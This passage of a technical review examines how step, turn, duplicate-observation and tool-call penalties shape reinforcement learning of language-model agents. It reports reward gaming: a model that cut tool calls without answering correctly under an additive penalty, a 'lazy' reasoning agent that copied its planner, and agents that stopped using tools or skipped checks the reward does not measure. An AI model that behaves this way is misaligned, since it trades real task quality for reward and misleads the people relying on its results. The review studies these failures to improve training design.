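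Removing the division by the standard deviation while keeping the prediction reward raised success to 51.6%. A run with neither reached 52.6%, so without the division, the reward neither helped nor hurt. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%. The main result also held on a small version of WebShop, where success was 1.0% with the division, 59.4% without it, and 60.4% in the ordinary baseline.

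Wang also tried other algorithms with the same prediction reward. GiGPO, introduced by Feng and colleagues, still divides within groups, and it collapsed too. PPO finished at 37.5%, RLOO at 40.6% and REINFORCE++ at 48.4%. RLOO and REINFORCE++ scored higher without the reward, at 44.8% and 55.2%, so it didn't help them even though they avoided collapse. Most of these results come from single runs, in a single-author preprint that covers one family of models. Still, healthy 4-billion-parameter runs with different random seeds differed by 4 to 17 points, far less than the gap between 1% and 52%.

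The result doesn't apply directly to a fixed step penalty. Wang's implementation treats each step as a separate sample and normalizes over up to 200 of them, so its advantages can be much larger than those in the Sokoban example. If this calculation scored each step with its own fixed penalty, every step of every failed attempt would have the same score, and subtracting the mean would remove the penalty. The Sokoban calculation applies only if the implementation first adds up the penalties over each episode.

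A conditional penalty differs from step to step. All of Wang's ALFWorld runs, including the healthy baselines, had a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and in all-failure groups the division could amplify this too. The baselines never collapsed, so amplification alone isn't enough to destroy a policy. It also matters which behaviour the small reward favours. An agent can solve the task while avoiding invalid commands, but not while staying somewhere predictable. A reward that the policy can't exploit may still do damage. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of similar variability, success fell to 23.4%, though not to zero.

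A related derivation in *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that updates become noisier under this kind of normalization when returns vary little. The practical effect depends on whether the small differences in returns carry useful information. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved training with dense, noisy rewards but made little difference in mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

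Amplification can also be useful. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a small model on 30 competition problems without giving it the answers. A response scored 1 if its answer agreed with the majority of the model's attempts and −1 otherwise. Responses in the majority could also gain or lose up to 0.05 based on statistics of the model's word probabilities. When all attempts agreed, this adjustment was the only difference between their scores, and its multiplier approximately cancelled out. Average accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher than after training without the adjustment. Each task took a single response, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would take fewer turns.

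*GDPO* (2026) describes a model that failed to learn a secondary reward without the division. After GRPO training on tool use, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the correct format 76% of the time, averaged over five runs. Without the division, it did so 0% of the time, although average accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%. A step penalty meant to shorten solutions could fail in the same way. In the all-success group in the table, removing the division reduces the shortest solution's advantage from 1.51 to 0.25.

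*ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training stability, argues that amplification helps agents learn the required format. Early in training, every attempt fails in many groups because of format errors, and in those groups GRPO amplifies a format penalty of 0.1 into a strong signal. Filtering out groups whose attempts all succeeded or all failed made formatting less stable under GRPO and lowered ALFWorld success from 62.4% to 49.6%. This fits the paper's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the filter removed the groups entirely, not just the amplified penalty.

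A step penalty can also interfere with filtering, because a filter that removes groups with identical returns would keep an all-failure group whose attempts differed in length. RAGEN's filter instead keeps the quarter of tasks whose returns vary most, which is two of the eight in each batch. With sixteen attempts per task, the returns of a group with one success have a standard deviation of about 2.4, compared with perhaps 0.2 for a group of failures of slightly different lengths. Such an all-failure group would therefore pass RAGEN's filter only when fewer than two of the eight groups contained both successes and failures.

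### Turn penalties hidden in the averaging

An algorithm can favour short interactions even when the reward contains no step penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, trace one such preference to the way a multi-turn version of GRPO averages over turns. They studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and another carries out the reasoning. Both agents are the same model with different prompts. The training objective divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns, which is meant to stop long attempts from dominating the update.

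Suppose that two different responses at the same point both lead to a correct answer, one in an attempt of two turns and the other in an attempt of six. If their advantages are equal, the response in the short attempt has a weight of 1/2 and the one in the long attempt a weight of 1/6. Zhang, Li and colleagues express the comparison as

‖g_S‖ / ‖g_L‖ = (T_L / T_S) / κ

where g_S and g_L are the two responses' contributions to the gradient and T_S and T_L are the numbers of turns. κ is the size of the long attempt's contribution relative to the short one's before the division by turns. With κ equal to 1, the response that led to the short solution gets three times as much reinforcement, even though both attempts received the same reward.

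The effect reverses when the advantages are negative. According to the formula from Zhang, Li and colleagues, the shorter of two bad attempts has the larger gradient, so the update discourages it more. Their text mistakenly says that it is "penalized less". *ARLArena* correctly describes the equivalent bias in averaging over tokens, which reinforces short successes more and discourages long failures less. Averaging therefore cannot replace an explicit step penalty, which always lowers the return of a long failure.

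RAGEN combines the step penalty with length averaging, since its objective divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's token count. In the all-failure example, the penalty gives the six-action attempt a positive advantage, and the averaging gives each of its tokens more weight because the attempt is short. If every action takes the same number of tokens, dividing the advantages by the number of actions gives 0.25 for the six-action failure and −0.09 for each ten-action failure. In the group with one success, the averaging outweighs the penalty among the failures. The same division gives −0.068 for the eight-action failure and −0.059 for each ten-action failure, so the update discourages each token of the shorter failure slightly more.

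In ReMA, the reasoning agent often began leaving its responses blank or repeating what the planner had said. In one example, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E. The reasoning agent gave a blank response and then repeated the planner's answer of 2,520. The correct answer is 1,260.

To measure laziness more generally, Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and recorded how much the next message changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell towards zero while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Instructing the agents not to give trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

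The evidence linking laziness to turn counts comes from the first 20 training steps, when lazy attempts consistently had fewer turns than the others. This is expected if the averaging favoured lazy attempts, but a blank response may also make the conversation shorter. An agent can also be lazy for other reasons, for example because the planner can already solve most of the problems alone.

The ablation is stronger evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues developed a method that removed the division by turns, rewarded messages that influenced what followed, and trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work when necessary. Restoring only the division lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all four benchmarks.

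| Benchmark | Full method | With division by turns restored | Without the reward for influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AMC23 | 62.5% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Gaokao2023en | 65.2% | 63.6% | 63.4% |
| Olympiad Bench | 52.3% | 47.9% | 45.3% |

The drop on AIME24 is only two of 30 problems, and the three-problem drop on AMC23 is hardly more informative. The consistent direction makes the result more convincing, but the ablation reports accuracy, not how many turns the agents took or how often they were lazy. Removing the reward for influence lowered accuracy by at least as much, which is consistent with the finding that removing the division reduced laziness but did not eliminate it.

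*ARLArena* tested a similar method, which averages over the tokens of each response. Compared with weighting all tokens in the batch equally, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 62.4% to 72.6% but lowered it on Sokoban from 83.9% to 68.7%. On WebShop, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 57.7% to 51.3%, while an 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 74.0% to 83.6%. These experiments concern the length of each response, not the number of turns, but they give little reason to expect a hidden preference for brevity to have the same effect on every task or model.

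## Does a step penalty help or hinder exploration?

In classical reinforcement learning, penalizing every action can make an agent explore more. This result concerns agents that keep a table with one value for each action in each state, and it depends on the table's initial values.

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, studied an agent that has to find a goal in an unfamiliar network of states. Each action always has the same outcome, which the agent learns only by trying it. The agent uses Q-learning, in which the table entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then choosing the best-looking actions from there on. Every entry starts at zero. The agent takes the action with the highest entry, receives a reward of −1, and replaces that entry with

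−1 + γU(s′)

where U(s′) is the highest entry in the next state and γ is the discount factor.

No entry can rise above zero, so every action the agent has tried has an entry of −1 or less, while untried actions still have 0. The agent therefore never repeats an action in a state until it has tried all the others there.

Suppose the agent stands in a hall with ten doors. One leads to the goal, and each of the other nine leads to an empty room whose only exit leads back to the hall. The penalized agent opens no door twice, so it opens 5.5 doors on average to reach the goal. If the agent instead receives 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, all its value estimates stay at zero until it first reaches the goal, so it rates all ten doors equally each time it returns to the hall. If it breaks ties at random, it opens ten doors on average.

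The difference is much larger when mistakes undo progress. Suppose each state has two actions, one that moves the agent a step closer to the goal and one that sends it back to the start. If the only reward is at the goal, the agent has to choose correctly many times in a row by luck. This takes about 1,000 actions on average with ten states and over a million with twenty. *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and DeJong, 2005) uses a task of this kind and describes early learning in such tasks as essentially a random walk.

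With the step penalty, the number of actions needed to reach the goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states. *Exploration with and without a Map* takes this bound from Koenig and Simmons (1993), *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, and adds that no learner without prior knowledge can guarantee a lower order of growth on every network. The proof uses a network in which the agent may have to try every action that leads backwards before it finds the one that leads forwards. When this network has 20 states, any learner without prior knowledge can need 1,330 actions.

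A learner that also remembers the layout can still do better on some networks. Koenig and Simmons describe one that takes the shortest known route to the next untried action. On one network with 21 states, it needs at most 194 actions, while the plain table learner can need 495 or more.

The penalty works here because it makes untried actions look better than tried ones, and other changes can do the same. Koenig and Simmons (1996) prove in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that changing the initial values also makes the problem tractable. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and every action's value starts at 1. Trying an action that leads to an unexplored state lowers that action's value to 0.9, so the agent prefers actions it hasn't tried, even without a step penalty.

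Lim and DeJong's experiments show how much optimistic initial values can matter without any step penalty. In one task, a hard-to-reach exit gives a reward of 10 and an easier one gives 1. Learners with low initial values quickly settled on the exit worth 1 and took an extremely large number of trials to leave it. Learners with high initial values found the better policy faster, and their advantage grew exponentially with the size of the task.

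The guarantee from Koenig and Simmons also requires that actions have fixed outcomes. If outcomes are random, one unlucky result can push a good action's entry below the others, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest entry may never try it again. Lim and DeJong prove that high initial values and a small, constant learning rate together make large underestimates unlikely.

### Why policy gradients lose this effect

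PPO, GRPO and their relatives have no entry for an action that the model hasn't tried. They adjust the probabilities of actions that the model has actually taken. The simplest form of the update, which *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a training framework for language-model agents, gives as background, is

∇J = E[ r(τ) Σ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ) ]

where r(τ) is the reward for episode τ, π(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step k, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode.

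Suppose a model looks for the egg in the fridge in 99% of its episodes and in a drawer in the other 1%. The egg is in the drawer, and every episode spent searching the fridge runs to the step limit. In a group of eight episodes, there is a 92% chance that the model never opens the drawer. All eight episodes then fail after the same number of steps and have the same return, so their advantages are zero and the update doesn't change the model. A table learner under a step penalty would try the drawer the next time it reached the same state.

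Without a baseline, a constant deduction has an effect that resembles exploration but cancels out over many episodes. If every episode returns −5, each update makes the actions the model just took less probable and all others more probable. In the example, 99% of episodes slightly lower the probability of choosing the fridge, and the remaining 1% push it up 99 times as hard. The deduction therefore adds noise to the update without changing its average direction, and subtracting a baseline removes that noise.

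PPO's critic predicts the return, but PPO uses those predictions to evaluate actions already taken, not to choose the next one. Optimism is fragile even in algorithms that use a network's value estimates to choose actions. *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control* (Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues) reports that it can disappear quickly in deep networks. A network shares its parameters across situations, so learning that one action has a low value can also lower its estimates for untried actions. The paper studies continuous control, but a language model's critic also shares parameters across situations.

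A table learner must also recognize when it has returned to a state. If a language model's state is the full transcript, it never returns to one, because the transcript gets longer with every turn. The model can notice from the transcript that it has already looked in the fridge, but a penalty on every step doesn't discourage looking there again any more than looking somewhere new.

### A penalty for seeing the same thing twice

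Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, tested a penalty that applies only when an observation repeats. Their algorithm stores every distinct observation from the current episode and deducts 1/40 of the success reward whenever the latest observation matches a stored one word for word. With a success reward of 10, as in the verl-agent code they built on, the penalty would be 0.25 per repeat.

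In the egg-heating run from ALFWorld, the agent first looks at countertop 1 early in its search and returns there at the end to put the egg down. Nothing on the countertop has changed, so the environment would presumably describe it in the same words, and the duplicate-observation penalty would deduct 0.25. Applying a penalty of that size to all ten actions would deduct 2.5. The duplicate-observation penalty therefore deducts much less from a sensible search, although it can still apply to a return trip that the task requires.

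A penalty for repeated observations applies more heavily to failed commands. ALFWorld responds to every command it can't execute with "Nothing happens.", so the first failure in an episode isn't penalized but each later one is, even if the agent tries a different command each time. Dupty and colleagues argue that this doesn't discourage information gathering, because a failed command leaves the environment unchanged and always gets the same reply. Their argument is reasonable in their set-up, where the prompt lists the admissible commands. In the TextWorld experiments by Wang and Ammanabrolu, which withhold the list, the same rule would penalize every wrong guess after the first, even though each one rules out a command.

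The paper also proves a simple result about coverage. Suppose an episode contains L observations, of which K are distinct, and each repeat costs c. The first observation is always new, so there are L − K repeats and the total penalty is

−c(L − K).

If L is fixed, the agent minimizes the penalty by seeing as many different things as possible.

A second part of the result concerns *entropy*, which measures how evenly the episode's observations are spread over the distinct ones. With D repeats, the entropy H satisfies

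log L − ((D + 1)/L) log(D + 1) ≤ H ≤ log(L − D).

A full ALFWorld episode has 51 observations, including the first. If 25 of them are repeats, their entropy is equivalent to an even spread over between about 10 and 26 different observations. With 10 repeats, the range is 30 to 41. Both limits rise as repeats decrease, so fewer repeats generally mean more varied observations.

The coverage result no longer holds if the agent can choose when to stop. An episode with ten observations, eight of them distinct, loses 2c, while one that ends after three distinct observations loses nothing, even though the agent has seen much less. This problem rarely appears in ALFWorld, because an agent that hasn't solved the task normally continues until the step limit. In WebShop, however, the agent can end an episode at any time by buying something.

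The proof also covers only behavior within an episode. A policy that opened the same cupboards in the same order every time would avoid the penalty without trying anything new from one episode to the next.

### Training with the penalty off and on

Dupty and colleagues used PPO to train two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on ALFWorld. Only one copy had the duplicate-observation penalty of 1/40. All other settings were identical, including the random seed, so both copies trained on the same games in the same order. After 100 training steps, each copy played 128 episodes in scenes from training and 128 in unseen scenes.

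| Measure | Seen scenes, off | Seen scenes, on | Unseen scenes, off | Unseen scenes, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Steps per episode | 37.9 | 31.0 | 40.5 | 32.7 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Different locations visited per episode | 4.68 | 6.17 | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Steps with a duplicate observation | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
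| Duplicate observations in failed episodes | 72% | 56% | 72% | 57% |
| Information-gathering actions that revealed something new | 43.5% | 67.4% | 40.4% | 67.1% |
| Failed commands after the first, per episode | 9.87 | 4.65 | 10.12 | 5.09 |

The drop in duplicate observations only confirms that the agent learned to avoid what the reward penalized. The other measures are more informative. The agent trained with the penalty visited more places in fewer steps and found the target object more often, especially in unseen scenes.

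The penalized agent explored more broadly before it gained any advantage in training success. Around step 50, the two agents had nearly the same training success rate (21.3% without the penalty and 20.7% with it) and the same average episode length of 44.8 steps, but the penalized agent saw 21.6 distinct observations per episode, compared with 14.7 for the other. These figures help to rule out shorter episodes as an explanation for the differences above. Shorter episodes alone could produce some of those differences, since an agent that solves the task early has less time to repeat itself. By step 100, the penalized agent also had a higher training success rate, at 49.3% compared with 41.9%.

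The evidence for more varied behavior across episodes is weaker. Over the 100 training steps, the penalized agent encountered about 116,000 distinct combinations of game and observation, 37% more than the other agent's 85,000. But it also saw 21% to 47% more distinct observations within each episode at the three points for which Dupty and colleagues give figures. That could explain most of the increase even if behavior varied no more between episodes.

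Better searching also explains only part of the gain in success, and the rest came from what the agent did after finding the target. Without the penalty, the agent found the target in 98 of the 128 episodes in seen scenes and solved 50. With the penalty, it found the target in 112 and solved 74. If its success rate after finding the target had stayed the same, the 14 extra finds would have added about 7 successes instead of 24. By the same calculation, finding the target more often accounts for about 14 of the 23 extra successes in unseen scenes.

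In one of the unseen games, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. Both agents quickly found the mug. The penalized agent took it to the fridge, cooled it and finished in eight steps. The unpenalized agent never cooled the mug because it kept issuing a command to go to the place where it already was, and 31 of its 50 steps returned "Nothing happens." The penalty helped here by discouraging a loop, which has little to do with exploration in the usual sense.

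Each setting had only one training run, so it's hard to say how much of the success gap would recur. The gap was 18.7 percentage points in seen scenes and 17.9 in unseen ones, but only 12 in the validation test at training step 100. In Wang's ALFWorld experiments, which used a larger model and a different algorithm, changing only the random seed could make a similar difference. The change in searching is more convincing than the exact gain in success, because it appeared early and was about as large in unseen scenes as in seen ones.

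### A narrow range of useful penalties

Dupty and colleagues also tried two other penalty sizes but describe the results without giving figures. A penalty of 1/100 of the success reward performed like no penalty, while 1/10 made training unstable. The helpful penalty was 1/40 of the success reward.

Even small penalties per repeat add up over an episode. Around training step 25, the unpenalized agent's episodes averaged 47 steps, and about 70% of those steps returned a duplicate observation, or roughly 33 repeats per episode. Penalizing those repeats would deduct about a third of a success reward at a ratio of 1/100, four-fifths at 1/40 and more than three success rewards at 1/10. The large deduction may explain why the harshest penalty was disruptive, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause. Since 1/40 was the best of three values, the comparison may overstate what a designer would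 gain from a first guess at the penalty size.

The paper's main result is less useful for judging the penalty, because the penalty was not the only difference between the agents compared. The penalized agent solved 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks after 300 training steps. PPO solved 54.4%, but that figure comes from Feng and colleagues, who trained for only 150 steps.

Dupty and colleagues did retrain GiGPO, and on seen scenes it solved 89.1% of the tasks, compared with 95.3% for their own agent. The comparison is again not clean, because the algorithms differ as well as the rewards. Per episode, the penalized agent used fewer commands to move around (7.3 instead of 10.2), but opened things more often (1.34 times instead of 0.74) and examined them more often (0.37 times instead of 0.07). In episodes where both agents found the target, the penalized agent had searched more locations beforehand (3.2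 instead of 2.3) and still found it slightly sooner. A designer would hope for this from a penalty on wasted steps, since the agent saved actions by moving less and still looked in more places.

It is unclear how much shorter the penalized agent's episodes are than GiGPO's, because the paper gives two sets of figures. In the detailed analysis, the penalized agent's episodes last 12.5 steps and GiGPO's last 14.7. Elsewhere the paper gives 22.0 and 32.3 steps for what appear to be the same two agents, without explaining the difference.

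On WebShop, repetition barely changed: 40.8% of the penalized agent's steps were repeats, compared with 43.3% for GiGPO. The penalized agent's success rate was 78.3%, well above the 65.0% that Feng and colleagues reported for GiGPO, but less repetition can hardly explain so large a gap. WebShop may also be a poor fit for the penalty, because an agent that returns to the search results to compare another shirt is penalized for revisiting the page.

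### What a penalty on every step would add

The duplicate-observation penalty never applies to a step that reveals something new. A uniform step penalty does, and a little algebra shows how the two are related. An episode with L observations has L − 1 steps, so a uniform penalty of c per step deducts c(L − 1). The duplicate-observation penalty can be written as

−c(L − K) = −c(L − 1) + c(K − 1).

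This is equivalent to a uniform step penalty with a refund of c for every new observation after the first. Dupty and colleagues tested the penalty and refund together, so their result can't show what happens without the refund, as in schemes like RAGEN's for Sokoban.

Their training figures show how the refund helps distinguish searching from repetition. Around training step 50, both agents' episodes lasted 44.8 steps, so a uniform penalty of 1/40 per step would have deducted 1.12 times the success reward from each, regardless of how much they repeated themselves. With the duplicate-observation penalty, the agent with about 23 repeats would lose about 0.58 and the one with about 30 would lose about 0.74. The update can therefore favor the better search before it leads to a success.

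A uniform penalty also favors searching once searching leads to success. By the end of the comparison, the penalized agent solved more tasks and its episodes were about seven steps shorter than the other agent's, so a uniform penalty would have given it a higher return on both counts. A uniform penalty might therefore discourage loops well enough in a model that already succeeds fairly often, but it helps much less before a model has learned to succeed, when exploration matters most.

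A step penalty can also discourage searching, a problem that a penalty on duplicate observations largely avoids. The agent receives the same penalty for looking in an unopened cupboard as for looking in an open one for the third time, and it offsets that penalty only if what it finds is useful enough. When the success reward is small or success is unlikely, the return can favor stopping over searching, as the threshold p > cn/R implies. With the duplicate-observation penalty, searching ten new places incurs no penalty in itself, however unlikely the search is to succeed.

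The Sokoban comparison by Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing a uniform penalty, although its two rewards differed in more than the penalty. In Sokoban the agent can see the whole board from the start, so even a comparison that changed only the penalty would be weak evidence about whether it discourages an agent from opening cupboards to see what is inside.

### Limits on the number of turns

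A limit on the number of turns also pressures an agent to be brief, and *AgentGym-RL* provides evidence on how this pressure affects exploration. Its reward ranges from 0 to 1 and depends only on the outcome, so its experiments test a turn limit, not a step penalty.

The first experiment varied the turn limit at test time. The limit ranged from 2 to 10 on a search task, in which the model looks up information before answering a question, and from 10 to 30 on a set of science tasks. All the models improved with more turns, but the gains levelled off for those that hadn't been trained with the paper's method.

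The second experiment varied the turn limit during training on the search task. With at most five turns, training was stable, but the short limit held back final performance. With at most ten, the model explored more deeply at first, but training often then collapsed into redundant and repetitive interaction. The longer limit therefore allowed more information gathering but did not ensure it. The duplicate-observation penalty targets this kind of repetition.

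*AgentGym-RL* starts with a short limit on the number of turns and raises it in stages. After a set number of training steps, the limit increases by a chosen amount, until the agent can interact for as long as the hardest tasks require. This is meant to let the model learn basic skills in short episodes before it has the freedom to wander. In the search task, this schedule eventually achieved a higher reward than a fixed limit of five or ten turns.

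A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 38.2% on the search benchmark, up from 18.8% before training. That improvement reflects all of the reinforcement learning, not just the growing limit. The relevant comparison is in the training curves, which cover only one environment.

These results support the worry that lasting pressure for short episodes suppresses useful exploration, as do the TextWorld experiments by Wang and Ammanabrolu, in which a tighter limit lowered success. But these results also suggest that pressure early in training can help by keeping an unskilled agent from filling long episodes with repetition. A fixed step penalty reduces returns most early in training, when most episodes are long failures, and reduces them less as the agent becomes faster.

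An agent loses no reward for searches within a limit, while a penalty gives it a reason to stop after one search even if two more would have made the answer slightly more reliable. We therefore can't use the damage from a tight limit to estimate the damage from a small penalty.

Some exploration failures may be unrelated to step penalties. Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced EPO, a training method for language-model agents, to address what they call an "exploration-exploitation cascade failure". According to Dupty and colleagues, EPO regularizes the policy's entropy over whole episodes and smooths changes in that entropy, which improved results on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. These results do not test the effect of a step penalty.

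Entropy regularization keeps the policy's choices from becoming too predictable, but this doesn't necessarily make the agent see more of its environment. For example, an agent looking for an egg learns nothing by choosing at random between two cupboards it has already opened, but it may find the egg by opening ten new ones in an entirely predictable order. Dupty and colleagues make a similar distinction, citing earlier work on state entropy which found that choosing actions at random mostly adds noise around one dominant path, while variety in the states visited leads to broader coverage. A uniform step penalty doesn't directly reward either kind of variety. It favors sampled episodes that ended sooner, and whether those episodes contained a better search depends on the task.

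## Does a step penalty lead agents to stop early, guess or skip checks?

An agent that learns to finish in fewer steps may have dropped useless steps or useful ones. To find out which, a designer can compare it with an agent trained the same way but without the penalty. The shorter behaviour is efficient if the penalized agent succeeds as often on tasks that neither agent trained on and its work is no worse in ways that the reward doesn't measure; otherwise it is a shortcut. For example, an agent that answers from memory may give the right name without a source. If the reward depends only on whether the name is correct, this answer earns as much as one with a source.

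Agents sometimes stop using their tools even without a step penalty, so it is important to compare penalized agents with unpenalized ones. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), which studies agents that answer questions about images, reports that tool use fell towards zero under standard reinforcement learning while accuracy improved. Agents trained without tools from the start had lower final accuracy, so the tools had helped the agent learn even though it ended up hardly using them.

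A fall in tool calls can also be an improvement. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts at GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require tools. They judged that 83% of the attempts contained calls that the agent could have left out or merged with a neighbouring call, and that 68% of all calls were removable. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), agents that reasoned for longer and made fewer calls performed better than agents that called tools often. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that many tool calls are unnecessary.

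A step penalty discourages work that the reward doesn't measure, however small the penalty ratio is. A small enough penalty leaves a step worthwhile if the step raises the measured success rate. But a step that improves only something else, such as whether the answer has a source, adds nothing to the return, so with any penalty the agent scores better by skipping it. Group normalization can then amplify this small difference in score when every attempt in a group succeeds.

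### Answering without searching

When the task is to answer a question, giving an answer ends the episode, so stopping early and declining to search are the same decision. A penalty on each search, action or turn favours both. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, tested a penalty of this kind on language models. Their method, OTC, multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with the number of tool calls. In the PPO version the factor is

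cos(mπ / (2m + c))

where m is the number of calls and c is the maximum allowed. With four searches allowed, a correct answer earns 1 without any search, 0.87 after one search, 0.71 after two and 0.5 after four. A wrong answer earns 0, however few searches the model made.

Because the factor multiplies the reward, the penalty for searching is smaller on hard questions. If the model would answer correctly 10% of the time without searching, one search is worthwhile if it raises that to about 11.5%. If the model would already be right 80% of the time, the search has to raise that to about 92%. Subtracting a fixed 0.13 per search would require a gain of 13 percentage points in both cases, so the model would need to reach 23% on the hard question. Multiplying also prevents the penalty from favouring quick failures, since all wrong answers score the same.

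This protection weakens if the designer also rewards correct formatting, because the factor then applies to the format reward too. A well-formatted wrong answer therefore scores higher with fewer searches. Wang, Qian and colleagues consider this acceptable because a failed attempt at least uses fewer resources when it makes fewer tool calls.

They also tried adding the factor to the reward for correctness instead of multiplying the two. The model then raised its reward by making fewer tool calls without answering correctly. With the search settings above, the additive reward is 1 for a wrong answer without searching and 1.5 for a correct answer after four searches, so four searches are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. This is the most direct report of a language model exploiting a penalty on tool calls, but it appears only in a footnote,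 without figures.

The main experiments compare OTC with Search-R1, which trains the same models on correctness alone. The table shows results without OTC, then with it, for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two question sets used in training. HotpotQA questions typically require the model to combine several facts.

| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions, accuracy | Searches per question | HotpotQA, accuracy | Searches per question |
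|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 | 27.9% → 26.0% | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.43 → 1.01 | 31.2% → 36.5% | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 | 38.0% → 38.3% | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 39.9% → 44.4% | 1.70 → 0.99 | 34.1% → 36.6% | 2.11 → 1.01 |

The number of searches fell in every case, while accuracy fell clearly only for the 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. However, the prompt changed along with the reward. The Search-R1 prompt, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduce in their survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, includes the words "can search as many times as you want", whereas the OTC prompt includes "make every search call count". Some of the reduction in searches may therefore come from the change in prompt.

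Wang, Qian and colleagues also tested the models on five sets of questions not used in training. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO was more accurate with OTC on all five and made at most about half as many searches. The 3-billion-parameter PPO model also searched less, but it was less accurate on four sets and no better on the fifth. With GRPO, the larger model gained accuracy on three sets but fell from 34.0% to 31.1% on 2Wiki, another set whose questions require several facts, as its searches dropped from 2.5 to 0.9 per question. By the success criterion, OTC usually made the larger model more efficient.

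Similar overall accuracy can also hide losses on individual questions. On Natural Questions, the larger PPO model with OTC was wrong and Search-R1 was right on 6.9% of questions, while the reverse was true of 6.5%. Two runs with the same reward would also disagree on some questions, so the penalty may not have caused all of these losses.

The results are sensitive to details of training. Wang, Qian and colleagues tried doubling the whole OTC reward, which doesn't affect how attempts rank against each other. The 7-billion-parameter PPO model searched more, and its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 44.6% to 35.4%. This drop is larger than any difference in the table, so it is hard to attribute a change of a few points to the penalty.

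Their mathematics experiments give a cleaner comparison because they kept the original prompt. The models could run Python code up to three times per problem. On the AIME 2024 competition, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 36.7% of problems both with and without OTC, but OTC reduced its calls from 2.1 to 0.7 per problem. On AIME 2025, its accuracy fell from 26.7% to 23.3% and its calls from 2.1 to 0.8. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0% on both tests, and its calls halved.

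*AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, describes OTC as consistently losing accuracy and cites a 14.2% drop. That figure appears to be the relative drop from 23.3% to 20.0%, which is one problem on a 30-problem AIME test. *AdaTIR* also allowed its own model only one call, while OTC allowed three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

These accuracy scores measure how often the final answer was right, but not whether the model had found a page or run a calculation that supported it. Wang, Qian and colleagues regard relying on internal reasoning as a benefit, and it may be one for arithmetic, but it could be a serious drawback when a fact might have changed since the model was trained.

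The GRPO version of OTC can also penalize useful searches because of one lucky guess. It gives the full reward only to correct attempts that match the fewest tool calls the model has ever used to answer that question correctly. If the model usually needs one search but once guesses correctly without searching, the minimum drops to zero, and a correct answer after one search receives 0.87 instead of 1 from then on.

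### When an agent stops using its tools

Ye and colleagues report a more severe case. They trained a 27-billion-parameter baseline with a conventional reward for using fewer calls, and partway through training it drifted towards making none. Such a collapse can be hard to reverse, because once the model makes no calls in any of a group's attempts, it can't learn from that group how much a search would have helped.

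Ye and colleagues argue that a failed attempt should always score below a successful one, and that subtracting a step penalty doesn't guarantee this. The ordering does hold if the largest possible total penalty is smaller than the difference between the rewards for success and failure. RAGEN's Sokoban meets this condition if we leave out the box rewards. But the condition applies only to the scores of finished attempts, so a policy that rarely succeeds can still score better on average by giving up, as we saw with the stopping threshold.

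Their own method sets a budget of calls for each task before training. It multiplies the reward by a factor that falls as the agent uses more of the budget, and counts missing evidence as extra calls. An attempt that makes no calls and answers incorrectly scores zero. The method also adds a successful attempt from the training data to each group, which lowers the advantage of failed attempts that made no calls when all the agent's own attempts in the group fail.

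None of the three models trained this way collapsed. On four held-out sets of multi-step questions, all three used fewer calls than before training. The 4- and 27-billion-parameter models kept or improved their success rates, but the 9-billion-parameter model lost some accuracy in completing the tasks. Because these comparisons are with the models before training, they can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the training.

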